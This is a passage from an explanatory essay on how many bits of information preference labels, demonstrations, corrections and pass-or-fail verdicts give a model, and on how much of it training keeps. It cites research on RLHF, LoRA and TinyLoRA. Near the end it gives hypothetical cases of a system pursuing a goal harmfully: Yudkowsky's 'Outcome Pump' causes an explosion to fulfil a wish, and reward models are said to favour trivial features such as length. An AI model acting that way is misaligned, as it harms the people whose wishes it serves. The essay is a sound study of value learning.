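Still, a person who changes their answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who gave the same neutral reply a score of 87 once and 54 another time. The reply answered a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers chose such cases for their inconsistency, so these examples don't show how common the problem is. Some of these raters may not have had a settled view, in which case there was no fixed intention for their labels to carry bits about.

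Developers can reduce noise by collecting several labels for each pair, but they then learn less about other pairs than if they had spread the labels out. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that it took at least three or four raters to reach moderate consistency, and about nine to reach good consistency for spoken answers. If each of nine raters is right 84% of the time, a majority vote is right about 99% of the time. But the nine labels together carry less than 1 bit about which answer is better, because there are only two answers to choose between. Nine labels on nine unrelated pairs could carry up to 3.2 bits.

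The Bradley-Terry model also needs a suitable score for each option. For a stretch of behaviour, such as part of a robot's route, developers usually add up the rewards earned along the way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this can fail. Two stretches each lose two points, but one consists of the best possible moves and the other of bad ones. Most people would probably prefer the good moves, but a learner that compares only the totals gives each stretch a 50% chance of being chosen and learns nothing from the person's choice.

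Knox and colleagues instead score each stretch by its regret, how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. Regret predicted people's choices better in a simple simulated world. The two approaches give the same answer when both stretches start in the same place and run to the end, and chance plays no part. Two complete answers to the same prompt nearly meet those conditions, so the objection matters more for robots and for agents that people judge partway through a task.

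### Rankings

To save time, OpenAI had its raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt instead of comparing two. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs but carries fewer than 36 bits, because the order of some pairs follows from the order of others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C.

Ranking three answers gives a result for each of the three pairs. Three pairs have eight possible combinations of results, but two of these are loops, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can produce. That leaves six orders, so the ranking carries at most 2.6 bits instead of 3. For four answers, the limit is 4.6 bits instead of 6. Nine answers form 36 pairs, which have about 69 billion possible combinations of results, but there are only 9! = 362,880 orders. A ranking of nine answers therefore carries at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits,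 about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could carry.

The same limit follows from treating a ranking as a series of choices, as the Plackett-Luce model does. The rater picks the best of nine answers, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. The choices carry at most log₂ 9 + log₂ 8 + … + log₂ 2 bits, which again comes to 18.5.

OpenAI encountered this redundancy when training a reward model. When the team shuffled all the pairs and treated them as separate examples, the model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The team attributed this to the strong correlation between pairs from the same ranking and to the repeated use of each answer. Training on all the pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting.

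### Graded preferences

Many developers also ask how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. Lambert describes a five-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that does not allow ties. A rating carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits on the first scale and log₂ 8 = 3 bits on the second.

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model to graded scales. It treats the person's judgment as a continuous quantity, equal to the true difference between the answers plus noise. A five-point scale records this quantity coarsely, and a yes-or-no label records only its sign.

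In his work on semantic rate-distortion, Nixon says a comparison carries about 1 to 2 bits if it also records how strong the preference is. He describes this range as a modelling assumption and does not derive it from data. The range is well above the 0.36 bits estimated for InstructGPT's labels.

Nixon's range depends on how accurately people choose among the five points. Suppose a person uses all five equally often, and their mistakes fall evenly on the other four. They would have to choose the intended point about 75% of the time to convey 1 bit, and about 96% of the time to convey 2 bits. They could be less accurate if they usually missed by only one point. The range would also require that the learner couldn't predict the answers and that training used the strength of the preference.

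The evidence does not support all of these conditions. In the repeat test, people often failed to choose even the same side, and the researchers left slight preferences out of their model tests because those answers were so inconsistent. According to Lambert, developers who collected preferences on the eight-point scale still reduced them to yes-or-no labels when training the reward model. Each resulting label can carry at most 1 bit, however precise the original answer was. Nixon's range may hold for careful raters on clear-cut questions, but a fraction of a bit is a better estimate for ordinary preference labels.

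### Bits per second

Richer questions take longer to answer, so bits per question can be misleading. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people judging whether words were positive or negative. Some labelled one word at a time. Others picked the most positive or most negative of several words and labelled it, or ranked all the words and marked where the positive ones ended. The researchers then used simulated raters based on human data to find how many answers a learner needed to reach 75% accuracy.

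| Question | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the cut-off | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

The figure of 6.9 bits comes from log₂(5!), the formula Martín-Urcelay and colleagues give for a ranking, although they print the result as 4.3 bits. Their results also fit the higher figure better, because multiplying the number of answers needed by the maximum bits per answer then gives 1,310, 1,404 and 1,319, which are almost the same. The match may be partly luck, since these are maximum values and not measurements of what the learner gained, but it is what one would expect if the number of bits determined how fast the learner improved.

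Ranking needed the fewest answers, but picking one word of four took slightly less time overall. All three methods are slow compared with typing, which can convey 10 bits per second. Labelling one word at a time delivers at most 0.23 bits per second.

Comparing two long answers is slower still. Suppose each comparison takes three minutes and carries 0.36 bits. In 2,000 hours of work a year, a rater would make 40,000 comparisons and supply about 14,000 bits. At 10 bits per second, they could produce 72 million bits in the same time. Most of those bits would concern wording rather than intention, so the real difference is smaller, but a rater still spends nearly all of their time reading rather than giving the system information.

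### Two preference datasets

InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts. If every ranking had covered nine answers and contained no mistakes, the dataset would have carried about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. With four answers per ranking, still without mistakes, it would have carried about 150,000 bits. Counting each pair in the nine-answer case as a separate bit would give nearly 1.2 million bits. Noise must have lowered the true total further, but agreement on single pairs isn't enough to determine by how much.

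Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a more recent public dataset, contains 40,476 comparisons labelled by people. If training uses only which answer each person preferred, the comparisons carry at most 40,476 bits, or about 5 kilobytes. At one bit per character, about 6,700 words of English prose carry the same amount. An eight-point scale would raise the limit to 3 bits per comparison, or about 15 kilobytes in total.

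The raters for HelpSteer3 appear to have been unusually consistent. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.890, where 1 is perfect. The formula used for InstructGPT requires a percentage of agreement, so we can't apply it to kappa. At InstructGPT's 0.36 bits per label, the dataset would hold about 14,000 bits, but the true figure is probably higher.

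*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) states that a reward function learned from people's choices cannot contain more information about what they want than the data on those choices. This follows from the data-processing inequality. A reward model may have billions of parameters, but whatever they encode beyond the choice data came from its earlier training.

Nobody outside the leading developers can make this calculation for their current models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also notes that the balance between human and AI labels is unknown. AI labels may improve training, but they add no information about what people want beyond what the AI system that produced them had already learned from people.

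### Demonstrations

A demonstration has a far higher limit, because the person chooses from every possible way of doing the task. If a task has 1,024 possible solutions, showing one of them can carry up to 10 bits. The set of possible written answers is far larger. InstructGPT's training began with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. If the demonstrations averaged 100 words, their text would come to about 7.8 million bits, nearly 13 times the maximum for the rankings.

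As with written instructions, most of those bits have little to do with the intention. Suppose the shop owner writes a model reply of 100 words to a customer who wants to return something late and have the replacement sent abroad. The reply contains roughly 600 bits of text, but it settles two of the 40 policies and so carries 2 bits about them. The assistant may also learn the owner's tone of voice from it, if that is part of what the owner wants. But the assistant can't always tell which features of the reply the owner chose deliberately.

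Noise also causes more errors when there are many options. A gap of 1.63 units between two scores gives a person an 84% chance of choosing the better one. If one solution out of 1,024 is better than all the others by the same gap, the formula gives the person only a 0.5% chance of choosing it, because so many slightly worse solutions compete with it. The demonstration would then carry about 0.006 bits. An 84% chance of success would require a gap of about 8.6 units, and the demonstration would then carry 7.7 bits.

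People usually demonstrate tasks much better than the first calculation implies, because they don't choose at random among a thousand solutions that are nearly as good. The β that fits someone's comparisons therefore may not fit their demonstrations, and Jeon and colleagues allow a separate value for each type of signal. A learner that sets β too low will treat a careful demonstration as noise, and one that sets it too high will treat accidents as intentional.

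In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative signal at first, and comparisons became more useful once the learner had a rough estimate of the reward function.

### Corrections and stop buttons

Someone who supervises an AI system sends a signal at every step, even by saying nothing. Suppose the shop owner reads each of the assistant's replies and objects to 1% of them, and the assistant assigns an objection that same probability. An objection then carries −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Silence carries only 0.014 bits, because the assistant assigned it a probability of 99%.

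The replies average about 0.08 bits each. Over 1,000 replies, the owner would make about ten objections, worth 66 bits in all, and the other 990 replies would together add about 14 bits. The total of about 81 bits is less than a tenth of what 1,000 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers would carry.

Even this assumes that the owner notices every mistake. Suppose instead that 10% of the replies are wrong and the owner catches only one in ten of those. The owner still objects to 1% of the replies, but silence is now only weak evidence that a reply was right, since it lowers the chance of a mistake from 10% to 9.1%. The average information about whether a reply was right falls to 0.034 bits per reply. An assistant that treated silence as approval would be wrong about one in eleven of the replies it counted as approved.

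How much an objection conveys also depends on its form. If the owner can only press a stop button, the assistant learns that something was wrong but not what. If the reply relied on five policies and exactly one was wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one, the assistant still needs log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits to find it. An owner who writes "We don't take returns after 30 days" also supplies those bits, for a total of about 9. If the right answer was one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities rather than a yes or no, a written correction could add another 10 bits.

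Objections are rare, so saying which policy is wrong raises the average only from 0.08 to about 0.10 bits per reply. But this detail greatly affects what happens next, because an assistant told only to stop may change a policy that was right and leave the wrong one in place.

A stop carries somewhat more information when the person could have done something else. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it or tell it what to do, which suggests that stopping it was the better response. If the shop owner has both a stop button and a text box, pressing the button may mean that the reply could not be fixed or that the owner was in a hurry.

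## How much of the signal training writes into the model

A prompt usually affects a single conversation. To change a model's behaviour more permanently, developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Training cannot keep more bits than the signal carries, and it often keeps far fewer. How much it keeps depends heavily on whether the signal is a full answer or only a judgment of the model's own attempt.

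### Answers and verdicts

In supervised training, the developer shows the model a worked answer, and training makes each word of that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and receives a score, often just pass or fail. Researchers call an attempt and its score an episode.

If the model already gives the right answer with probability p, that answer carries −log₂ p bits. A pass-or-fail verdict on one attempt carries an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is at most 1.

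| Chance the model already gives the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0.00002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

On a hard task nearly every attempt fails, so another failure provides little information. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about 870 pass/fail verdicts to receive as many bits as one worked answer provides.

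On average, a full answer carries at least as many bits as a verdict, because anyone who has the answer can work out the verdict. The last row seems to favour verdicts because it compares a single outcome with an average. The model would gain far more than 0.15 bits if another answer turned out to be right.

Suppose the shop owner's assistant guesses all 40 policies at once, and the owner says only whether the whole set is right. The guess has a one in 1.1 trillion chance of being right, so the verdict carries about 0.00000000004 bits. Writing out the policies would carry 40 bits, and saying how many of the 40 guesses were right would carry about 3.7. But if the assistant already knew 39 of the policies, the same verdict would carry one bit.

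*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, tests this contrast on the toy task of memorising a number between 1 and N. In theory, a learner shown the number needs the same small number of episodes for any N, while a learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of episodes proportional to N. The post reports that 60 small training runs matched this prediction.

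### Bits per token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, so it gets a training signal at every token. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a reward.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates how much information a model receives per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning (RL). Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes some 16 bits, or about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is. For most of pretraining, the context makes the next token predictable enough that it adds only about 3 bits. In RL, models that reason at length before answering often write more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so a pass-or-fail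 verdict supplies less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. The essay's guess is that the longest tasks models could complete half the time in 2025 took a million tokens per attempt, which would mean less than 1 bit per million tokens.

These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. A score for partial success can also carry more than 1 bit, though according to the essay, a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value. For example, the exact wording of a hasty online comment takes many bits to specify but is of little use to anyone.

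The essay tentatively suggests that the shortage of bits mainly limits the breadth of a model's abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks developers choose, but it should produce fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere than pretraining did. The essay supports this with examples from game-playing systems, but it remains a hypothesis.

### How small an update can be

If each attempt supplies at most 1 bit, the change training makes to the model should fit in very little space. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested this prediction with adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's large matrices. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, determines how many parameters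 are added.

The argument applies to policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use for language models. After each attempt, the method computes how to change the parameters to make that attempt more probable. It then multiplies this change by a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. The direction of the change depends on what the model wrote, not on the score. By the data-processing inequality, any information the update carries about the scoring rule must therefore come through the advantage, which carries at most 1 bit if it can take only two values.

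Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt was judged right or wrong, so the 320,000 verdicts carried at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter for this model, with a rank of 1, has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits.

As predicted, the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters, both here and on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. In a larger experiment with a different model and harder problems, adapters of different sizes and full training also had almost identical learning curves. But in supervised training, small adapters fell behind when the dataset was too large for them. Text supplies up to about 1 bit per token, so 10,000 worked solutions of 300 tokens each could contain 3 million bits.

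These results fit the argument, but they don't measure how many bits the model learned. The count of 320,000 bits applies to a model that passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10%, it would fall to about 150,000, and a model that never passed would learn nothing. Thinking Machines Lab notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning might get more information from each episode, for example by training the model to predict what it will observe.

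### How many bits an adapter holds

Counting parameters gives only a rough idea of storage. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured storage in bits by training adapters to memorise random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so it contained 704 bits. Nothing in a random sequence is predictable, so if the trained model could encode one in 200 bits, it must have stored the other 504.

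On a small model, the adapters held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 under full training. Adapters of about 37,000 parameters held 3.06 bits per parameter in the layers that process each token separately, but only 2.03 in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. All these figures are lower limits, because the totals were still rising slowly when training stopped.

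Storage per parameter rose with rank in this test, from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 bits at rank 16. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that lower ranks can be more efficient, but it used a different test, which measured how well adapters memorised knowledge under a fixed training set-up. Total capacity grew with rank in both tests.

These measurements also lower an estimate that the Oxford Martin essay uses as a check. The essay assumes that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which leaves room to store 3 bits per token. At about 4 bits per parameter, there is room for only 0.4 bits per token. Pretraining could still store thousands of times more information per token than a verdict given after 10,000 tokens supplies.

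Storage clearly does not limit human input. Tan and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. That is more than the 72 million bits a person could produce in a year of full-time instruction. The rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model contain at most 610,000 bits and would easily fit in a rank-1 adapter.

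### What training keeps

Training does not necessarily store the bits, even when there is room for them. Tan and colleagues compared supervised training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at each problem and rewards those that score above their average. Both used the same small model, adapter size and 2,000 training prompts.

Before training, the model got 77% of three-digit additions right, and both supervised training and GRPO raised this to about 95%. Tan and colleagues estimated how much each adapter had stored about its particular training sums by measuring how much better it predicted the answers to those sums than to new ones. They then subtracted the same difference measured for adapters trained on other sums. The supervised adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples and the GRPO adapter about 57, though each could have held millions.

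The other task included questions about secrets that the model could not work out, such as "What is the code of user80400?" Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% of those in eight-digit codes, while GRPO stored none.

GRPO could not teach the model eight-digit codes because the model never guessed one correctly. Its failure with two-digit codes is more surprising. When a code appeared 64 times in the training data, the model made 1,536 guesses at it over the run, and up to ten were right. A single correct guess is enough to identify the code, so the verdicts sometimes carried all 6.6 bits of a two-digit code. GRPO failed to store them in the model because a few rewards among so many attempts barely changed the model's probabilities.

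The same could happen to a person with an unusual wish. Suppose the shop owner wants every late refund to include a voucher for the local bakery. If the assistant never offers one, the owner can reject a thousand replies without conveying that wish. Even if the assistant offers one by chance, the owner's approval of that single reply may barely change the model. The owner would do better to write the rule down or demonstrate it.

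### Training thirteen numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method for training a model with very small updates. Each matrix in the model gets a few fixed random patterns of change. Training adjusts only the settings that control how strongly each pattern is applied, and the whole model can share the same settings. With 13 settings of 16 bits each, the entire update takes 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

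Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, was trained on 7,500 GSM8K problems. A program checked whether each final answer matched the stored one. When training changed only 13 parameters, the model scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised training. With 120 trained parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%.

The run went through the 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, which produced 90,000 verdicts. These could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the trained parameters could hold at most 208, or about 0.03 bits per problem. The model therefore can't have memorised the answers during this training.

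The size of the improvement is less certain. The paper's text puts the model's score before training at 76%, which makes the gain 15 percentage points. But a table in the paper lists this model's starting score on GSM8K as 88.2%, and gives 76.0% for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. If the model started at 88.2%, training 13 parameters added only about 3 points, and supervised training made the model worse. The table covers a different training run and takes its starting scores from earlier work, so different testing methods may explain part of the gap. Still, the 76% in the text matches the smaller model's score, which suggests that the two models' scores were mixed up.

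The table offers better evidence for small updates, because it covers five other, mostly harder tests as well. After reinforcement learning on MATH problems, the average over all six tests was as follows:

| Parameters trained | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

The result may also depend on what the model already knew. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. They suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs for the task, so that training only has to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

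*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extended the approach beyond mathematics to programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. The compressed updates were on average about 14,800 times smaller than those of ordinary adapters and kept 84% to 97% of the performance.

They also proved a limit on how far performance can fall on new problems. The limit depends on the size of the update and the number of training problems. For an update of 208 bits and 7,500 problems, it is about ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, if one samples many answers to each problem. The guarantee assumes that the original model had not already seen the training problems, which is in doubt for Qwen.

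### Few bits about the right thing

Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a model within a few hundred updates even if it supplies very few bits, perhaps because nearly all of those bits concern the goal. A verdict depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, whereas supervised training on a worked solution tries to reproduce every word, including whether the writer put "thus" or "so".

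The 13-parameter experiment supports this. When an adapter can hold only 208 bits, supervised training has to spread them over the wording of thousands of solutions, while reinforcement learning does not. But the worked solutions also differed from the model's own way of writing, which may partly explain why supervised training did worse.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It uses TinyLoRA with ten models from four families and replaces reinforcement learning with a search. The search tries a setting of TinyLoRA's few parameters, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next setting. It doesn't use the text of the attempts, so the verdicts are its only source of information about the task.

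Averaged over the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the search overtook GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts, compared with 101,000 for the full GRPO runs. At most about 2,000 bits of verdicts were therefore enough to match GRPO's result. The comparison favours the search somewhat, because Kulkarni and colleagues measured accuracy with the model always choosing its most probable next token, which the search could optimise directly and GRPO could not. The comparison also shows how soon the search caught up, but gives little indication of how much either method improved a given model.

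Zhu and colleagues report a result that complicates this explanation. They first trained a larger adapter by reinforcement learning, then used it as a teacher to guide a tiny adapter on every token the tiny adapter wrote. On mathematics, the tiny adapter got about 10% more reward this way than when it was trained directly on verdicts. Detailed signals can therefore work well even in a very small update, if they come from a good teacher and apply to what the model itself writes.

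A small number of bits also suffices only when the model is already close to the goal. With 208 bits, training can select one of at most 2²⁰⁸ possible updates, each a slight variation on a model that can already use language and do arithmetic. No 208-bit update of this kind could teach a random network to read. Large improvements are therefore compatible with so few bits, because the model already had most of what it needed before the first verdict.

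### From automatic checks to human verdicts

All of these experiments used automatic checks, such as comparing a final answer with a stored one or running tests on a program. The limit of 1 bit per pass-or-fail verdict also applies when people give the verdicts, because it depends only on the number of possible verdicts. Training on human verdicts likewise does little to reinforce behavior the model rarely tries.

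At three minutes each, 90,000 human verdicts would take 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The 2,000 verdicts that the search needed would take about 100 hours. If people were right 84% of the time, as estimated for InstructGPT's raters, detecting the same difference in pass rates would take a little over twice as many verdicts, or about 216 hours. One person could do that, but none of these experiments tested it.

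It is also uncertain whether human wishes would fit in such small updates. Pretraining prepares a model unusually well for solving school mathematics, and an answer key fixes what counts as right. A person's wishes may be less familiar to the model, and the person may judge the same reply differently next week. Morris and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to fields such as creative writing.

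### Why practice against a reward model adds nothing about the person

In RLHF, a reward model scores the attempts in place of a person. It can supply millions of scores, but they contain no more information about the person than the labels it learned from.

An answer key has the same limit. If each of the 7,500 GSM8K answers takes 10 bits to specify, the key contains 75,000 bits. Each verdict based on the key can carry up to 1 bit, but all the verdicts together, however many there are, can't carry more than 75,000 bits about which answers are right.

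For a reward model, the limit follows from the data-processing inequality. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that passing the labels through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling new attempts adds none. If the shop owner compares ten pairs of replies and the assistant then practises on a million replies scored by the resulting reward model, the owner has still contributed at most 10 bits.

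A reward model may still predict the owner's choices better than ten labels alone would allow, because it usually starts as a pretrained language model that has already learned a great deal about what people tend to like. Pretraining is therefore a good reason to doubt that the only preferences in the model come from the data collected for it, which *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the presumptions behind RLHF. But pretraining contributes the same information for every shop owner, so if two owners give identical labels to identical pairs, the same training procedure produces the same reward model for both, however different their wishes are.

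Information can also be lost at this step. *InfoRM* (2024) describes reward models that rely on trivial features of the training examples instead of what matters to people. If the owner's preferred replies happen to be longer, for instance, the reward model may learn to favour length instead of the refund policy the owner cared about.

In practice, training with a reward model still tends to work better than training directly on the labels. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods should give the same result if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the trained model can represent the same set of preferences. In experiments on summarising text, they found evidence against several explanations for the difference, including the idea that training on newly generated summaries is enough to explain it.

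The best-supported explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple rule for judging is easier to learn from limited labels, and the model can then learn through practice to write answers that satisfy it. The shop owner's labels may be enough to show that replies must never promise a refund after 30 days. The assistant may still need thousands of attempts to learn to follow that rule when the customer is angry, the parcel is damaged or the item was a gift bought months earlier. Through these attempts, it works out what the rule requires in each case, using information that the labels and pretraining had already supplied.

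Developers need new labels to learn more about the person. Lambert describes collecting preferences in rounds, on answers from the current family of models. A new label on a recent answer can settle a question that did not come up in earlier rounds, providing at most 1 bit of information that more training on the existing labels could not have supplied.

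## How many bits an intention needs when little is shared

To convey an intention, people must send, and training must keep, as many bits as the intention needs. That number is highest when the learner, unlike a pretrained model, shares little background knowledge with the person.

### A task, a set of preferences and human values

To convey a single task, a person has to pick out an acceptable plan. If a delivery robot has 1,000 possible plans and only one is acceptable, picking it out takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. If 100 of the plans are acceptable, it takes log₂(1,000/100) ≈ 3.3 bits. A more capable robot needs more instruction for the same task, because it has more ways to go wrong. With a million possible plans and the same 100 acceptable ones, the task takes about 13.3 bits.

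Standing preferences have to cover situations that haven't come up yet. The shop owner's 40 policies take 40 bits only if none has exceptions. Suppose the right answer also depends on three yes-or-no facts about the order, such as whether the item arrived damaged. Each policy then has eight cases, and an assistant that can't guess one case from another needs 320 bits. With ten such facts, each policy has 1,024 cases.

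| What the owner has to convey | Bits with no mistakes | Bits with 1% wrong | Bits with 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 policies without exceptions | 40 | 37 | 21 |
| 40 policies that depend on three facts | 320 | 294 | 170 |
| 40 policies that depend on ten facts | 40,960 | 37,651 | 21,750 |

The last two columns give the rate-distortion minimum. Every extra fact doubles the bits needed, while going from 10% mistakes to none doesn't quite double them. For preferences like these, the range of situations matters more than accuracy. But the table treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the owner cares about only a tenth of the 40,960 answers, and the assistant knows which ones, about 4,100 bits are enough.

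Human values cover everything people care about, in any situation a powerful system might bring about. Nobody has a list of the possibilities, so we can't count them as we did for the shop. Most writers instead use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. This is the description length when the receiver is just a computer, with no knowledge of people.

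### The burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argues that even a single task can require all of human values. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a suitable outcome occurs. The user sets the probability of a reset after each outcome.

A user in a wheelchair tries to use the pump to save their mother from a burning building. The pump can't process English, so the user identifies her with a photo and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body through the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck.

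The user could add that she must survive, but they also want her unhurt and not traumatised. They would let the family dog die to save her, but would rather avoid it. Each of these conditions takes more bits, and the user can't tell in advance which ones will matter for the pump's next solution. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The request sounds short to us because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building.

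The harder the system searches for extreme outcomes, the more this conclusion applies. Suppose firefighters would normally have a 1 in 10 chance of rescuing her, and an explosion would have a one in a million chance of throwing her clear. If the pump required only that she end up outside, a rescue would be 100,000 times as likely as an explosion, though she could still fall from a window. The explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only when the settings favour it by a factor of more than 100,000, which can happen when the user asks for as much distance as possible. A short request is therefore safer with a system that tends to do ordinary things.

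In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky denied that he had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand or predict human values. He wrote that the essay is about how complex those values are, which matters for what a system's goals must include. A system might correctly predict that the user would hate the explosion and still cause it, if nothing in its goals depended on that prediction.

### The case for a long description

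The Arbital reference article *Complexity of value* (edited by Yudkowsky, last updated in 2016) sets out the general thesis that no short description of a goal would lead an AI system to do acceptably well by human standards if the system couldn't learn more from people afterwards.

Part of the thesis is that human values consist of many independent facts. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These are hard to reduce to one another. Freedom may make people happy, for example, but a powerful system designed only to maximize happiness would have more effective methods, such as making a large number of brains that are always as happy as possible.

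Arbital illustrates this with a user's attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI system. The system first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. The user explains that relationships should be real, and the system asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the user's answers supplies bits the system could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

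Another part of the thesis is that no clever formula will shorten these facts. Arbital points out that most 1,000-byte strings can't be compressed, and that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be shortened to 990 bytes. The actual fraction is far smaller, about 1 in 10²⁴, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits, and 1 in 1,024 is the figure for saving only ten bits.

However, this calculation applies to strings chosen at random, and human values did not arise that way. English text isn't random either, and a good predictor can compress a page of it to about an eighth of its stored length. Failed attempts to find a formula for human values, including Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure, are better evidence for the thesis.

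Arbital contrasts values with factual knowledge, which has a simple core of preferring explanations that are simple and fit the evidence. Human brains evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, and later worked out how the planets move. If values have no such core, a system that handles many moral problems well may still fail on a new kind, like the shop assistant who can't guess one case from another.

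The thesis also holds that values are fragile. If an exact description of them took 1,000 bytes (an illustrative figure), a system with 950 of those bytes might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. For example, it might get everything about a good life right except that someone has to be conscious to experience it. If values are this fragile, accepting a few errors will not reduce the number of bits needed.

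Arbital makes an exception for what it calls "meta" solutions, such as a system that tries to learn what people want and asks when it is unsure. With such a system, people may not have to write down all their values, even if the thesis is right about how complex those values are.

### What people are born with

The size of the human genome sets an upper limit on how much information the inherited part of human values can contain. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each has four possibilities, or 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Dearnaley's *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* uses a round figure of 10 billion bits, which also covers some basic biochemistry and the genomes of enough crops to feed people.

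Much of the genome may have no effect on values. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* gives two estimates of how much of the genome is functional. About 80.4% shows biochemical activity, but natural selection has kept only about 8.2% similar across mammals. That 8.2% is about 490 million bits, and only some of those affect the brain.

But to get from a genome to values, the receiver would have to simulate how people develop and live together. Dearnaley accepts that this could take a ludicrous amount of computing power. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026) adds that a few bits would be enough with unlimited computing power, because simple physical laws ultimately produced both people and their surroundings. A useful estimate therefore has to include a realistic limit on computation, which the genome figure leaves out.

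The same post attributes a much smaller estimate to Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces motivation. He estimates that the brain's inborn "steering system" would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal description of a program. If a line has 40 characters and each character carries about one bit, 5,000 lines come to 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. That is less information than two of the 20,000-word charters considered earlier would contain. But nobody has written this program, so the figure is an informed guess.

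### What experience adds

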